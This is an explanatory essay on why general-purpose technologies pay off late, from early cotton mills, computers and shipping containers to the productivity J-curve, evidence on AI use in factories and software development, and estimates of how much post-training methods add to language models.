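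The researchers used metallurgy and paper milling as comparisons because both received new technology from Britain but had already organised work in plants for centuries. About 38% of metallurgy plants and 12% of paper mills survived. Productivity rose at both good and bad plants in the two industries.

Floor plans of 58 cotton mills suggest that owners were learning how to lay out a mill. Mills built before 1820 had anything up to seven storeys and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills tended to have about three storeys and to be half as wide as they were long. These records over-represent large, well-known mills, so they probably understate how much early owners experimented.

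Newer mills were 58% more productive than older ones in 1806. The difference was similar after Juhász and colleagues allowed for newer machinery, but had disappeared by 1840. If the delay had come from owners learning to operate the machines, the oldest mills should have done best, because they had the most practice. The pattern fits later owners copying better layouts while earlier ones were stuck with the buildings they had. American factory owners had much the same problem with electricity a century later.

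We can't attribute the whole rise in output per worker to better organisation, though. Metallurgy improved almost as fast without having to reorganise, by 2.35% a year compared with 2.42% in spinning. The evidence is stronger on why productivity varied so much among French mills at first than on how much of their later gains came from layout. The machines were already worth using in a badly designed mill, so only part of the benefit was delayed.

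### Computers and the Solow paradox

Businesses could buy electronic computers from the early 1950s and personal computers from the mid-1970s. American productivity growth nevertheless slowed in the 1970s and stayed slow. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up sharply after 1995.

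Crafts compares his results for steam with growth accounting for American businesses by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. The table combines Oliner and Sichel's figures for everything other than information technology (IT). IT here means computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment.

| Contribution to growth in labour productivity (percentage points a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
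|---|---|---|---|
| More IT equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Productivity gains in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

On these figures, IT accounts for the whole acceleration after 1995. It also accounts for half of all productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, when Solow made his remark. Its contribution then was already larger than steam's had ever been. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much from computers.

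Early studies concluded that IT was relatively unimportant, and economists changed their minds only after the investment boom of the late 1990s, according to *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008). *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* describes how economists were by then beginning to agree that both making and using IT had contributed to the faster productivity growth.

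They agree less about whether the revival was a delayed payoff from complements. The contribution of total factor productivity outside the IT industries fell from 0.61 points a year in the early 1990s to 0.47 after 1995. We might expect it to have risen if the main cause had been offices learning to use their computers. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) also traced much of the gain in total factor productivity to the industries that made computers and chips. A simple explanation is that hardware became much cheaper and firms bought a lot more of it. If so, the revival came mostly from progress in the core technology.

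However, growth accounting bases equipment's contribution on its share of income, regardless of what a firm has to do to make the equipment useful. Firms may have bought so many computers in the late 1990s only because they had spent years on software, training and new procedures that made them worth buying. Much of that spending was intangible investment, which the productivity J-curve is meant to account for.

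Paul David, who wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer*, returned to the subject in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (1999). Economists had blamed the productivity paradox on poor measurement, on inflated expectations, or on the time needed for learning and further inventions. David thought a new general-purpose technology should produce all three effects. He may well be right, but this makes it difficult to say how long the complements to computers took to arrive. The answer also depends heavily on the starting date, since the delay until 1995 is over forty years if counted from the first commercial computers and about twenty if counted from the first personal computers.

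### Containers and X-rays

The shipping container is a cleaner example because its core technology, a metal box, worked from the beginning. In April 1956 the American trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted oil tanker. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* reports that loading loose cargo cost almost $6 a ton at the time, while McLean's company could load containers for about 16 cents a ton.

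A container that only one company's cranes and trucks could lift was of limited use to anyone else. McLean's containers were 35 feet long, while those of Matson, a Pacific shipping line, were 24 feet. Ports needed large cranes and open storage yards in place of warehouses, and shipping lines needed vessels with slots for containers. Dockworkers' unions also had to accept losing a great deal of work. Ports and shipping lines each had little reason to invest before the other did, which is the problem Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described.

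International committees agreed on standard sizes and corner fittings during the 1960s, and regular container services across the North Atlantic began in 1966. By the early 1970s containers carried much of the general cargo on the busiest routes between rich countries. The wait for complements was about ten years, and the payoff took perhaps another five. The two periods overlapped somewhat, since container traffic was already growing while the committees were still arguing about sizes.

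X-rays came into use with hardly any lag. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery at the end of December 1895, and within weeks doctors in several countries were using X-rays to examine broken bones and find needles or bullets in the body. Many physics laboratories already owned the necessary vacuum tube, high-voltage coil and photographic plate. A surgeon could look at the picture and then operate as usual.

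Even so, the first use of X-rays brought only part of their eventual value. Early tubes were unreliable, and William Coolidge did not introduce a much steadier design until 1913. Hospitals also needed time to set up X-ray departments and train people to run them. If we counted from Röntgen's announcement to routine use in ordinary hospitals, X-rays would look much slower. Steam would look faster if we counted only to its early use in pumping water out of mines, which came long before it affected national productivity. Some of the contrast between fast and slow technologies therefore comes from measuring a first use in one case and an economy-wide effect in the other.

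### New chess programs on old computers

Software can make an existing computer more valuable. Chess makes this effect unusually easy to measure because players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results against other rated players. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, had a rating of about 2850 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, and its program was simple by later standards.

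In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how well a modern chess program would have played on older machines. He ran about 10,000 games with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, limiting how many positions it could examine, and matched each limit to the speed of an old processor. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second, and an ordinary 486 desktop computer from 1994 ran at about 70 million. By this estimate, a home computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if someone had written the right program. Hippke estimated that the advantage of modern programs was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

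Hippke revised the dates in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using records of how fast Stockfish ran on old processors. Stockfish would have needed a home computer from 1997 to reach that level. Programs of the time reached it on home computers only around 2006, about nine years later. Hippke considers the revised estimate closer to reality. Neither estimate accounts for careful adaptation of Stockfish to old hardware, which might have made it several times faster.

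A third test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found the opposite. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, but good home processors had become only about eight times faster over that period. Hippke attributes 50 to 70% of the improvement over those years to software, although he tested only fast games.

Programmers in 1997 probably could not have written Stockfish 8, so this large gain was probably not available to them. Its developers test each change in thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of computing power, and they could draw on two more decades of ideas. Better hardware may therefore have helped produce the software that later got much more out of old hardware. The advantage also shrank on very slow machines, so a good program still needed a reasonably good computer.

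Once the software existed, though, players could install it and get the full benefit the same day, without anyone else having to act. The container required ports, shipping lines and unions to agree, and French mill owners often had to abandon their buildings. Across these cases, the payoff seems to come fastest when the makers of the complement can deliver it without users having to change much. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since people usually choose such cases because they make good stories.

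### How typical are the long lags?

Historians and economists study steam, electricity and computers partly because they took so long to pay off, so a typical lag estimated from these cases would almost certainly be too long. It would be fairer to measure many technologies in the same way.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They wanted to know how long after an invention each country adopted it. Records of the first use are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of the growth in use. Leaving out their adjustments for income, they fitted a curve of this form:

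log of use in year *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × log(*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the year of adoption. The last term rises steeply soon after *T* and then flattens, so a country where use is still rising steeply probably adopted the technology recently. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

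The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35, which means that a minority of very long lags pulled up the average. Comin and Hobijn (2010), the published version, gives an average of 45 years. Later work with more technologies found much the same: 42 years in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) and 41 in a study of 31 technologies by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*

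Lags of several decades are therefore common even outside the famous cases, but their length varies widely between technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular invention.

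Newer technologies have generally spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption shrank by 4.3 years for every decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so digital technology alone can't explain it. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag for a technology invented a century later is about half as long in rich countries and 70% shorter in developing ones. Solar power, with a lag of 56 years, and electric cars, with 37, are among the exceptions. These figures depend on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people drove electric cars around 1900.

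Some of the apparent shortening may be an artefact of the data. Fink and colleagues include 4G mobile networks, which began in 2009, but their data end in 2023, so no country could yet show a forty-year lag for 4G. A technology from 2009 that will take forty years to spread isn't in the data, because the researchers selected technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. This problem is smaller for nineteenth-century inventions, which have had time to spread, so the long-run decline is probably real, but the very short lags for the latest technologies are less trustworthy.

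The same selection leaves out inventions that never got the complements they needed. From a sample of successes, we can learn how long successful technologies took to pay off, but not how often promising ones do. Famous cases have the same weakness, since few people write histories of inventions that have yet to pay off.

These studies measure how long a technology took to reach a country, and the average includes many poor countries that adopted it long after the pioneers. They don't measure how long the pioneers waited for a missing complement, or when productivity rose. Electricity's average of 49 years therefore describes a different delay from the forty years that American factories took, although the two figures are close. To find the typical wait for a complement, researchers would have to list core technologies when they first worked, without knowing which would succeed, and then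 follow all of them.

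## How does the productivity J-curve work, and do firms using AI show one?

Economists date many of these lags from productivity statistics, which are wrong in a fairly predictable way while firms reorganise around a new technology. A firm that spends a year retraining staff and rewriting its procedures seems to become less productive, because official figures record the wages but mostly miss the intangible investment they pay for, such as new skills and procedures. When the new procedures start to work, the firm sells more with the same recorded staff and equipment, so its productivity seems to jump. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point. Part of the apparent long delay before a technology raises productivity could be measurement error, and their model gives a way to estimate how much.

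### Where the error comes from

In growth accounting, which Crafts used for steam, the measured gain in productivity over one year is:

measured gain = Δ*Y* − *w*Δ*L* − *r*Δ*K*

Here *Y* is recorded output, *L* is labour, *K* is ordinary capital such as machines and buildings, and Δ means the change over the year. The weights *w* and *r* are what one more unit of labour or capital adds to output. Economists usually infer them from wages and the cost of capital, which is reasonable if markets are competitive.

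Now suppose the firm also makes intangible investments worth *U* in a year. These build up into a stock of intangible capital, *H*, and each unit of the stock adds *ρ* to output every year. The firm's true output is *Y* + *U*, and it has three inputs instead of two. The correct calculation is:

true gain = Δ*Y* + Δ*U* − *w*Δ*L* − *r*Δ*K* − *ρ*Δ*H*

Subtracting this from the measured gain leaves the error:

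measured gain − true gain = *ρ*Δ*H* − Δ*U*

Dividing by *Y* turns this into a gap between growth rates. The two terms have opposite effects, and the second is usually larger at first. When a firm begins to reorganise, its intangible investment rises quickly while the stock is still small, so statisticians miss a lot of output and measured productivity is too low. Later the investment levels off or falls, but the stock still contributes to output. Statisticians now miss an input and count its contribution as productivity. Once neither the investment nor the stock is changing, the measured growth rate is correct again.

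A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of goods a year. In year 2, the firm moves some of them from making goods to redesigning how it works. Each unit of redesign adds 0.2 units to output in every later year.

| Year | Redesign work done (*U*) | Stock of past redesign (*H*) | Goods sold (*Y*) | Missed input (0.2 × Δ*H*) | Missed output (−Δ*U*) | Measured productivity growth |
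|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 | −10 | −10.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 82 | +2 | −10 | −8.9% |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 86 | +4 | 0 | +4.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | +4 | +10 | +16.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 112 | +2 | +10 | +12.0% |
| 7 | 0 | 60 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

True productivity growth is zero in every year. If we count the redesign as output and the accumulated stock as an input, 100 workers always contribute 100 units. But someone who measured only goods sold per worker would report an 18% fall followed by a 37% rise, and would probably look for a breakthrough in year 5.

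Customers still have to wait. The firm sells less than before for three years, doesn't beat its old sales until year 6, and makes up the lost sales only in year 9. But in the model its efficiency never falls, and the later surge is a return on money it had already spent. For a delayed payoff in the sense used here, the useful figure is the wait from year 2 to year 6. The depth of the dip is a poor guide to how well the new technology works.

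In this example the firm could have shortened the wait by redesigning everything in year 2, but the full model includes adjustment costs that make this unattractive. The faster a firm installs new capital, the more ordinary output it loses per unit installed, so it spreads the work over several years.

### Pricing what nobody recorded

Statisticians don't observe *U* or *H*, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that hidden investment accompanies recorded investment. If each recorded dollar spent on software comes with *m* unrecorded dollars of training and reorganisation, the gap becomes:

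true growth − measured growth = *m* × (*I*/*Y*) × (*g*<sub>I</sub> − *g*<sub>K</sub>)

*I* is now recorded investment in software, *g*<sub>I</sub> is its growth rate, and *g*<sub>K</sub> is the growth rate of the software stock. Suppose *m* is 9, software investment is 2% of output and growing by 8% a year, and the software stock is growing by 5% a year. Official figures then understate productivity growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.54 percentage points a year. If investment growth drops to 3%, they overstate it by 0.36 points. If the two growth rates are equal, there is no error, even though firms are making large hidden investments.

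The researchers used stock market values to estimate *m*. Investors should be willing to pay for a firm's good procedures and skilled staff even if these don't appear in its accounts, so a firm worth far more than its recorded assets may own a lot of intangible capital. In a 2018 draft, the researchers compared the market value of American public companies with their recorded assets from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, as expected. Each dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98 of market value, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

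They had no similar company data for software and hardware, so they took an estimate from a 2002 paper by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, in which each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, and rounded it down to $10.

In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, counting hidden investment in hardware and software, total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. These are gaps in the level of productivity. The increase from 11.3% to 15.9% over thirteen years means that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

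Most of the gap came from software. In the 2018 draft, software alone raised the productivity level by about 18% and hardware by about 4%. Hardware had already entered the later phase, in which official figures slightly overstate growth. R&D is a large investment with much hidden value, but it made almost no difference because companies have done it at a steady pace for decades. A technology needs both a rapid build-up and costly complements to distort official statistics much.

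### Why the estimates are shaky

The 2018 draft put the gaps at 15.9% in 2004 and 22% in 2017, so the published estimate is more than a quarter lower. The $12 figure has a standard error of about $4, so anything from $4 to $20 is fairly consistent with the data. Because the correction is proportional to the hidden part, sampling error alone could make it a third as large or twice as large.

There are also reasons to doubt that share prices measure intangible capital at all. The model assumes that firms are competitive and their shares are correctly priced. But a software company might be valuable because its customers can't easily leave, in which case the method counts some monopoly profit as hidden investment. Companies with good prospects may also buy more computers, so computers would be correlated with high share prices without having contributed to them. And the draft's yearly estimates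 for R&D rise and fall substantially with the market, but American companies can't have gained and lost that much know-how from one year to the next.

The direction of the error seems much safer than its size, because firms clearly do spend a lot on reorganisation and training.

Even taken at face value, the estimates explain less than one might hope. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, and hidden investment seems an obvious suspect. The draft's figures for total factor productivity growth point the other way:

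| Percent a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Adjusted for intangibles | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, so the slowdown becomes larger. This result depends on the assumption that each dollar of software brought the same amount of hidden investment throughout, and it would change if later projects needed more reorganisation.

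The same figures help address the unsettled question of whether computers paid off late. The gap between official and adjusted productivity became noticeable only in the 1990s, so this kind of mismeasurement can't explain much of the Solow paradox, which economists were already discussing in 1987. In the late 1990s, official growth was almost a percentage point lower than adjusted growth, which means that firms were mainly making hidden investments during the boom. If they had mainly been benefiting from earlier ones, official growth should have been higher than adjusted growth.

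Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked in 2018 whether AI was already affecting the growth figures. American GDP grew by 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17% from 2010 to 2017. In an economy of $19.5 trillion, the difference comes to $107 billion a year. Companies' recorded investment in AI was $26–39 billion in 2016, so they would have had to make $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each recorded dollar to account for the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when companies were spending far less on AI. Their calculation shows that hidden investment could explain the difference, but testing whether it does requires data on firms that use AI.

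### AI in American factories

The best evidence on whether individual firms go through a J-curve comes from manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of factories. The survey covered 2021, before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly tools such as machine vision to spot defects and software to predict when equipment would fail. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 28,500 plants answered and 22.8% of them used AI.

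Plants with more AI did better on average, but they were also larger, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. After they also controlled for machinery, management, education and other software, a plant that scored one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. The true short-run effect may be worse, because well-run plants tend to adopt new technology first, which would normally make the effect of AI look better than it is.

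To deal with this bias, they looked for a factor that affects whether a plant uses AI but has no other connection to its productivity. They used the plant manager's answer about whether a lack of AI expertise was a barrier. Plants without this barrier used more AI, and they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44%.

McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% loss only to plants on the margin, whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, and not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted it anyway. A loss that large would be very hard to believe for a typical factory. Plants without the barrier used only about 8% more AI. If this means roughly 0.08 standard deviations, the method started from a productivity difference of about 5% and scaled it up some twelve times, which would magnify any flaw in the comparison by the same factor.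 For example, a manager who has never thought about AI won't name expertise as a barrier, and may run a less productive plant for other reasons.

The first version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* described its evidence for the J-curve as causal. By December 2025 the researchers presented the same method as one part of a "collage of evidence". Other comparisons, including one that tracked changes within firms between 2012 and 2017, also tended to find losses. A short-run loss is therefore likely, and a few percent seems a much better guess for its size than 44%.

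The researchers also found that plants using AI held more half-finished goods, which suggests that work was getting stuck between stages. These plants bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants had the largest losses, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well for them, such as reviewing production targets and tracing problems to their cause. In a well-known study of a car plant, workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the line. AI could easily disrupt a system like that before replacing it.

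McElheran and colleagues conclude that the dip reflects costly adjustment and not just mismeasurement. The two can be hard to tell apart. In the invented example, a survey would also have found an 18% loss of sales per worker, even though the firm was investing. But a plant that drops good management practices loses intangible capital it already had, and correcting the accounts would not make that loss an investment. At least for older plants, part of the dip seems to be a real loss.

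The evidence for the upward part of the curve is weaker. Between 2017 and 2021, labour productivity at younger plants grew by about 2% more for each standard deviation of AI use. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8%, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. These comparisons include only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that adopted AI and then failed. The researchers also don't know which year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022. They could not follow the same plants through a decline and recovery, so they can't say how long the dip lasts.

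Plants that did not use AI but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere had about 40% higher labour productivity, estimated by the same method that produced the 44% loss. This number is probably too large for the same reasons. But if some such benefit exists, a study of only the plants that use AI will make the technology seem worse than it is.

### More code, fewer extra products

AI might pay off sooner in software than elsewhere, because programmers took up generative AI early and can install a new tool in minutes. Gains on single tasks did come quickly. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which randomly selected developers were given an AI assistant that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The margin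 of error was wide, from about 6% to 46%, but the random selection makes the comparison fair.

Later AI tools write far more of the code, but the gains shrink between writing code and finishing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. They compared developers who started using a tool with similar developers who had not, before and after adoption. The number of commits, or saved batches of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The rise was 140% once developers added agents that they direct step by step, and 180% once they added agents that work on their own.

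Projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30%, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues checked four large app marketplaces and found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the shrinkage to the work that people still do, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. To see what it implies, suppose that producing software takes coding and human checking, and that the two are equally important at the start. With this elasticity, output follows the formula:

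output = (0.5 × coding<sup>−3</sup> + 0.5 × checking<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

If coding rises by 180% and checking stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if checking also rose by 180%, so would output. The equal weights are invented, so the result is close to the 30% that researchers observed partly by luck. The calculation still shows how a huge improvement in one step can add very little output until someone improves the next step, which is how a complementary innovation can have a large and sudden effect.

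*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. (A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues review before it goes into the product.) Hiring doesn't explain the rise, since the increase was slightly larger than average among the 246 developers who were there at both times. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not go up, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall.

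The company's monthly spending on one of its AI tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about twenty times as much, while pull requests rose by about 70%. Each additional pull request still cost only about $45, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time. But that figure excludes other AI tools and, more importantly, the hours that colleagues spent on reviews.

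Developers can also inflate their pull request counts when management is tracking them, by splitting one large change into three small ones. Releases, which Demirer and colleagues counted, are a better measure for this purpose because they are closer to something a customer can use. Neither study shows a J-curve, because output didn't dip at either stage and nobody has yet seen a later surge. The studies found a bottleneck, which would lead to a delayed payoff only if firms found a way around it, perhaps by redesigning review or having AI do more of it.

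### The national figures

US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew while hours stayed the same. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6%, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported, so one shouldn't read much into a single quarter.

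| Growth in output per hour (percent a year) | Nonfarm business | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

The longer averages are more informative. Productivity growth since 2019 has clearly been faster than in the previous business cycle, but only just above the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity has barely changed, whereas in the 1920s factories led the surge.

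Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts that digital technology will match the great inventions of the past, that productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charity. According to *the coming productivity growth* (2021), Gordon thought the historical record made this unlikely, although he expected a small boost as the pandemic pushed firms to digitise. Brynjolfsson is well ahead and would win if growth averaged roughly 0.8% a year from now on.

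Winning the bet would not settle whether AI caused the faster growth. Growth since 2019 has left output per hour about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. If AI raises output by 26% wherever people use it, as in the coding experiments, they would have to use it in about a fifth of all working hours to account for that 5%. Narayanan cites an early estimate of 0.5 to 3.5%. Use has grown since, but ChatGPT didn't exist for the first three years of the period, so AI very probably isn't the main cause of the improvement since 2019. In the past year, however, growth was 0.9 points above the old rate, and on the same assumption AI could have produced all of that by spreading to another 3 or 4% of working hours. That seems quite possible, though the figures for the whole economy can't confirm it.

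The model gives only weak support for describing the recent growth as the upward part of AI's J-curve. Official figures overstate productivity growth when investment in a technology is growing more slowly than the stock of it, and firms are still rapidly increasing their spending on AI. If hidden investment is rising along with that spending, AI should currently be making measured productivity growth too low. Fast growth would then have to come from something other than the payoffs of past reorganisation, such as AI tools that help immediately, or the large amount of new equipment per worker, which raises output per hour without raising total factor productivity.

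Without separate data on hidden investment, the J-curve can also fit almost any result, since slow productivity growth could mean that firms are investing and fast growth could mean that the investment is producing returns. To test it properly, researchers would need to record firms' yearly spending on reorganising around AI and check whether those that spent the most during the dip gained the most afterwards.

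## How much usable ability has post-training added?

Productivity figures depend on everyone who uses a model, so they are a poor measure of what developers gain from post-training. Researchers usually compare test scores with and without a particular method instead. Most of the methods available in 2023 raised scores on the tests that suited them by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, then improved mathematics and science scores by as much as very roughly a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Both estimates are rough and come mostly from tests with clear right answers.

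### What the methods do to a model

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three ways to train a base model further: on examples of good answers, on human preferences, and on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on examples is the simplest. The model still learns to predict the next word, but from questions followed by good answers, so an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a question.

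To train on human ratings, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, usually on a scale where:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than another is preferred 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

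Chain-of-thought reasoning lets a model do more calculation before it answers. A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so if it has to answer a long multiplication at once, it gets only a few tokens' worth. Writing out the steps gives it much more, and it can also read its earlier results back from the text. In 2023 users mostly got this behaviour by asking for it in the prompt, while developers of reasoning models train for it.

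They do so largely through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts the same problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. In one common version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and training compares each score with the average of 0.25, so it strengthens the right attempts with a weight of 0.75 and weakens the wrong ones with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 fail, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method needs a base model that is already fairly good. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with 1.6% for a model that solves it one time in a thousand.

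Tools let a model do more without storing more knowledge. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a sum for a calculator, and ordinary software runs the request and inserts the result into the text. Scaffolding can manage a sequence of these steps. For example, a program might prompt the model for a plan, run the code it writes, and return any error messages for correction until the code works.

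### Turning a higher score into compute

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test may represent a very different amount of progress from a ten-point gain on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore use the compute-equivalent gain, *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute that went into the enhanced model and *C′* is the compute a model without the enhancement would need to get the same score. In principle, both models should get the best possible results from their compute. Nobody trains an enormous model just to measure *C′*, so the researchers often looked for an existing larger model that the enhanced one had beaten.

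Toolformer's developers trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. By that estimate, Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests was more than 20, because 20 times the compute was not enough to match it. The extra training took about 0.1% of the compute used in the original run.

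Toolformer did better than GPT-3, so matching it would have taken even more compute than the estimate of "more than 20" implies. But the true gain could be lower, because the calculation assumes that GPT-3 used its compute well. OpenAI trained GPT-3 before researchers discovered that a smaller model trained on more text would have been a better use of the same compute. A well-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less than 20 times Toolformer's compute.

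The result also depends heavily on how quickly scores rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *s* points, and the enhancement adds *g* points, then:

compute-equivalent gain = 10<sup>*g*/*s*</sup>

Suppose an enhancement adds 12 points on each of two tests. Its compute-equivalent gain is about 16 times on a test where ten times the pretraining compute adds 10 points, but 1,000 times on a test where that much extra compute adds only 4 points. A very large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that pretraining was a very inefficient way to get that ability.

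### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results for a range of enhancements. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column shows the cost per use relative to the same model without the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and time | About 0.1% | Same |
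| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Same |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| A prompt to work step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
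| Further training on clean scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Same |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language tests, none on many more | About 0.31% | Same |

Most gains in the survey were above 5, and some were above 20. Enhancements with no one-time cost often cost much more to use.

InstructGPT was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained on example answers and human ratings, and its gain of over 3,900 is by far the largest for a single method. A base model learns to continue text, and a bigger one mostly continues it more convincingly, so pretraining improves instruction-following slowly. Matching even a moderate improvement through pretraining alone would therefore take an enormous amount of compute. InstructGPT did not become thousands of times more capable in general, since it showed no gain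 on many other tests. But a model that does what people ask is far more useful than one that may reply to a question with more questions, and that is the kind of difference one would look for in a delayed payoff.

The gains in the table usually can't be multiplied together, because two methods often correct the same errors. Some combinations still help a lot. On two mathematics tests, training on scientific text gave a gain of over 67, and adding a majority vote among many answers raised it to over 2,000. The vote also made each use take at least 64 times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues leave open how much a large set of enhancements could add in total.

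They also have little confidence in any single estimate, since they ran no experiments of their own. Most of the scores come from the papers that introduced each method, and researchers rarely publish methods that didn't help. The survey is therefore better evidence of what successful enhancements can do than of what the average attempt does. The gain can also depend on model size. Step-by-step prompting, for instance, generally helps larger models more, so estimates from 2022 and 2023 models could be too low for later ones.

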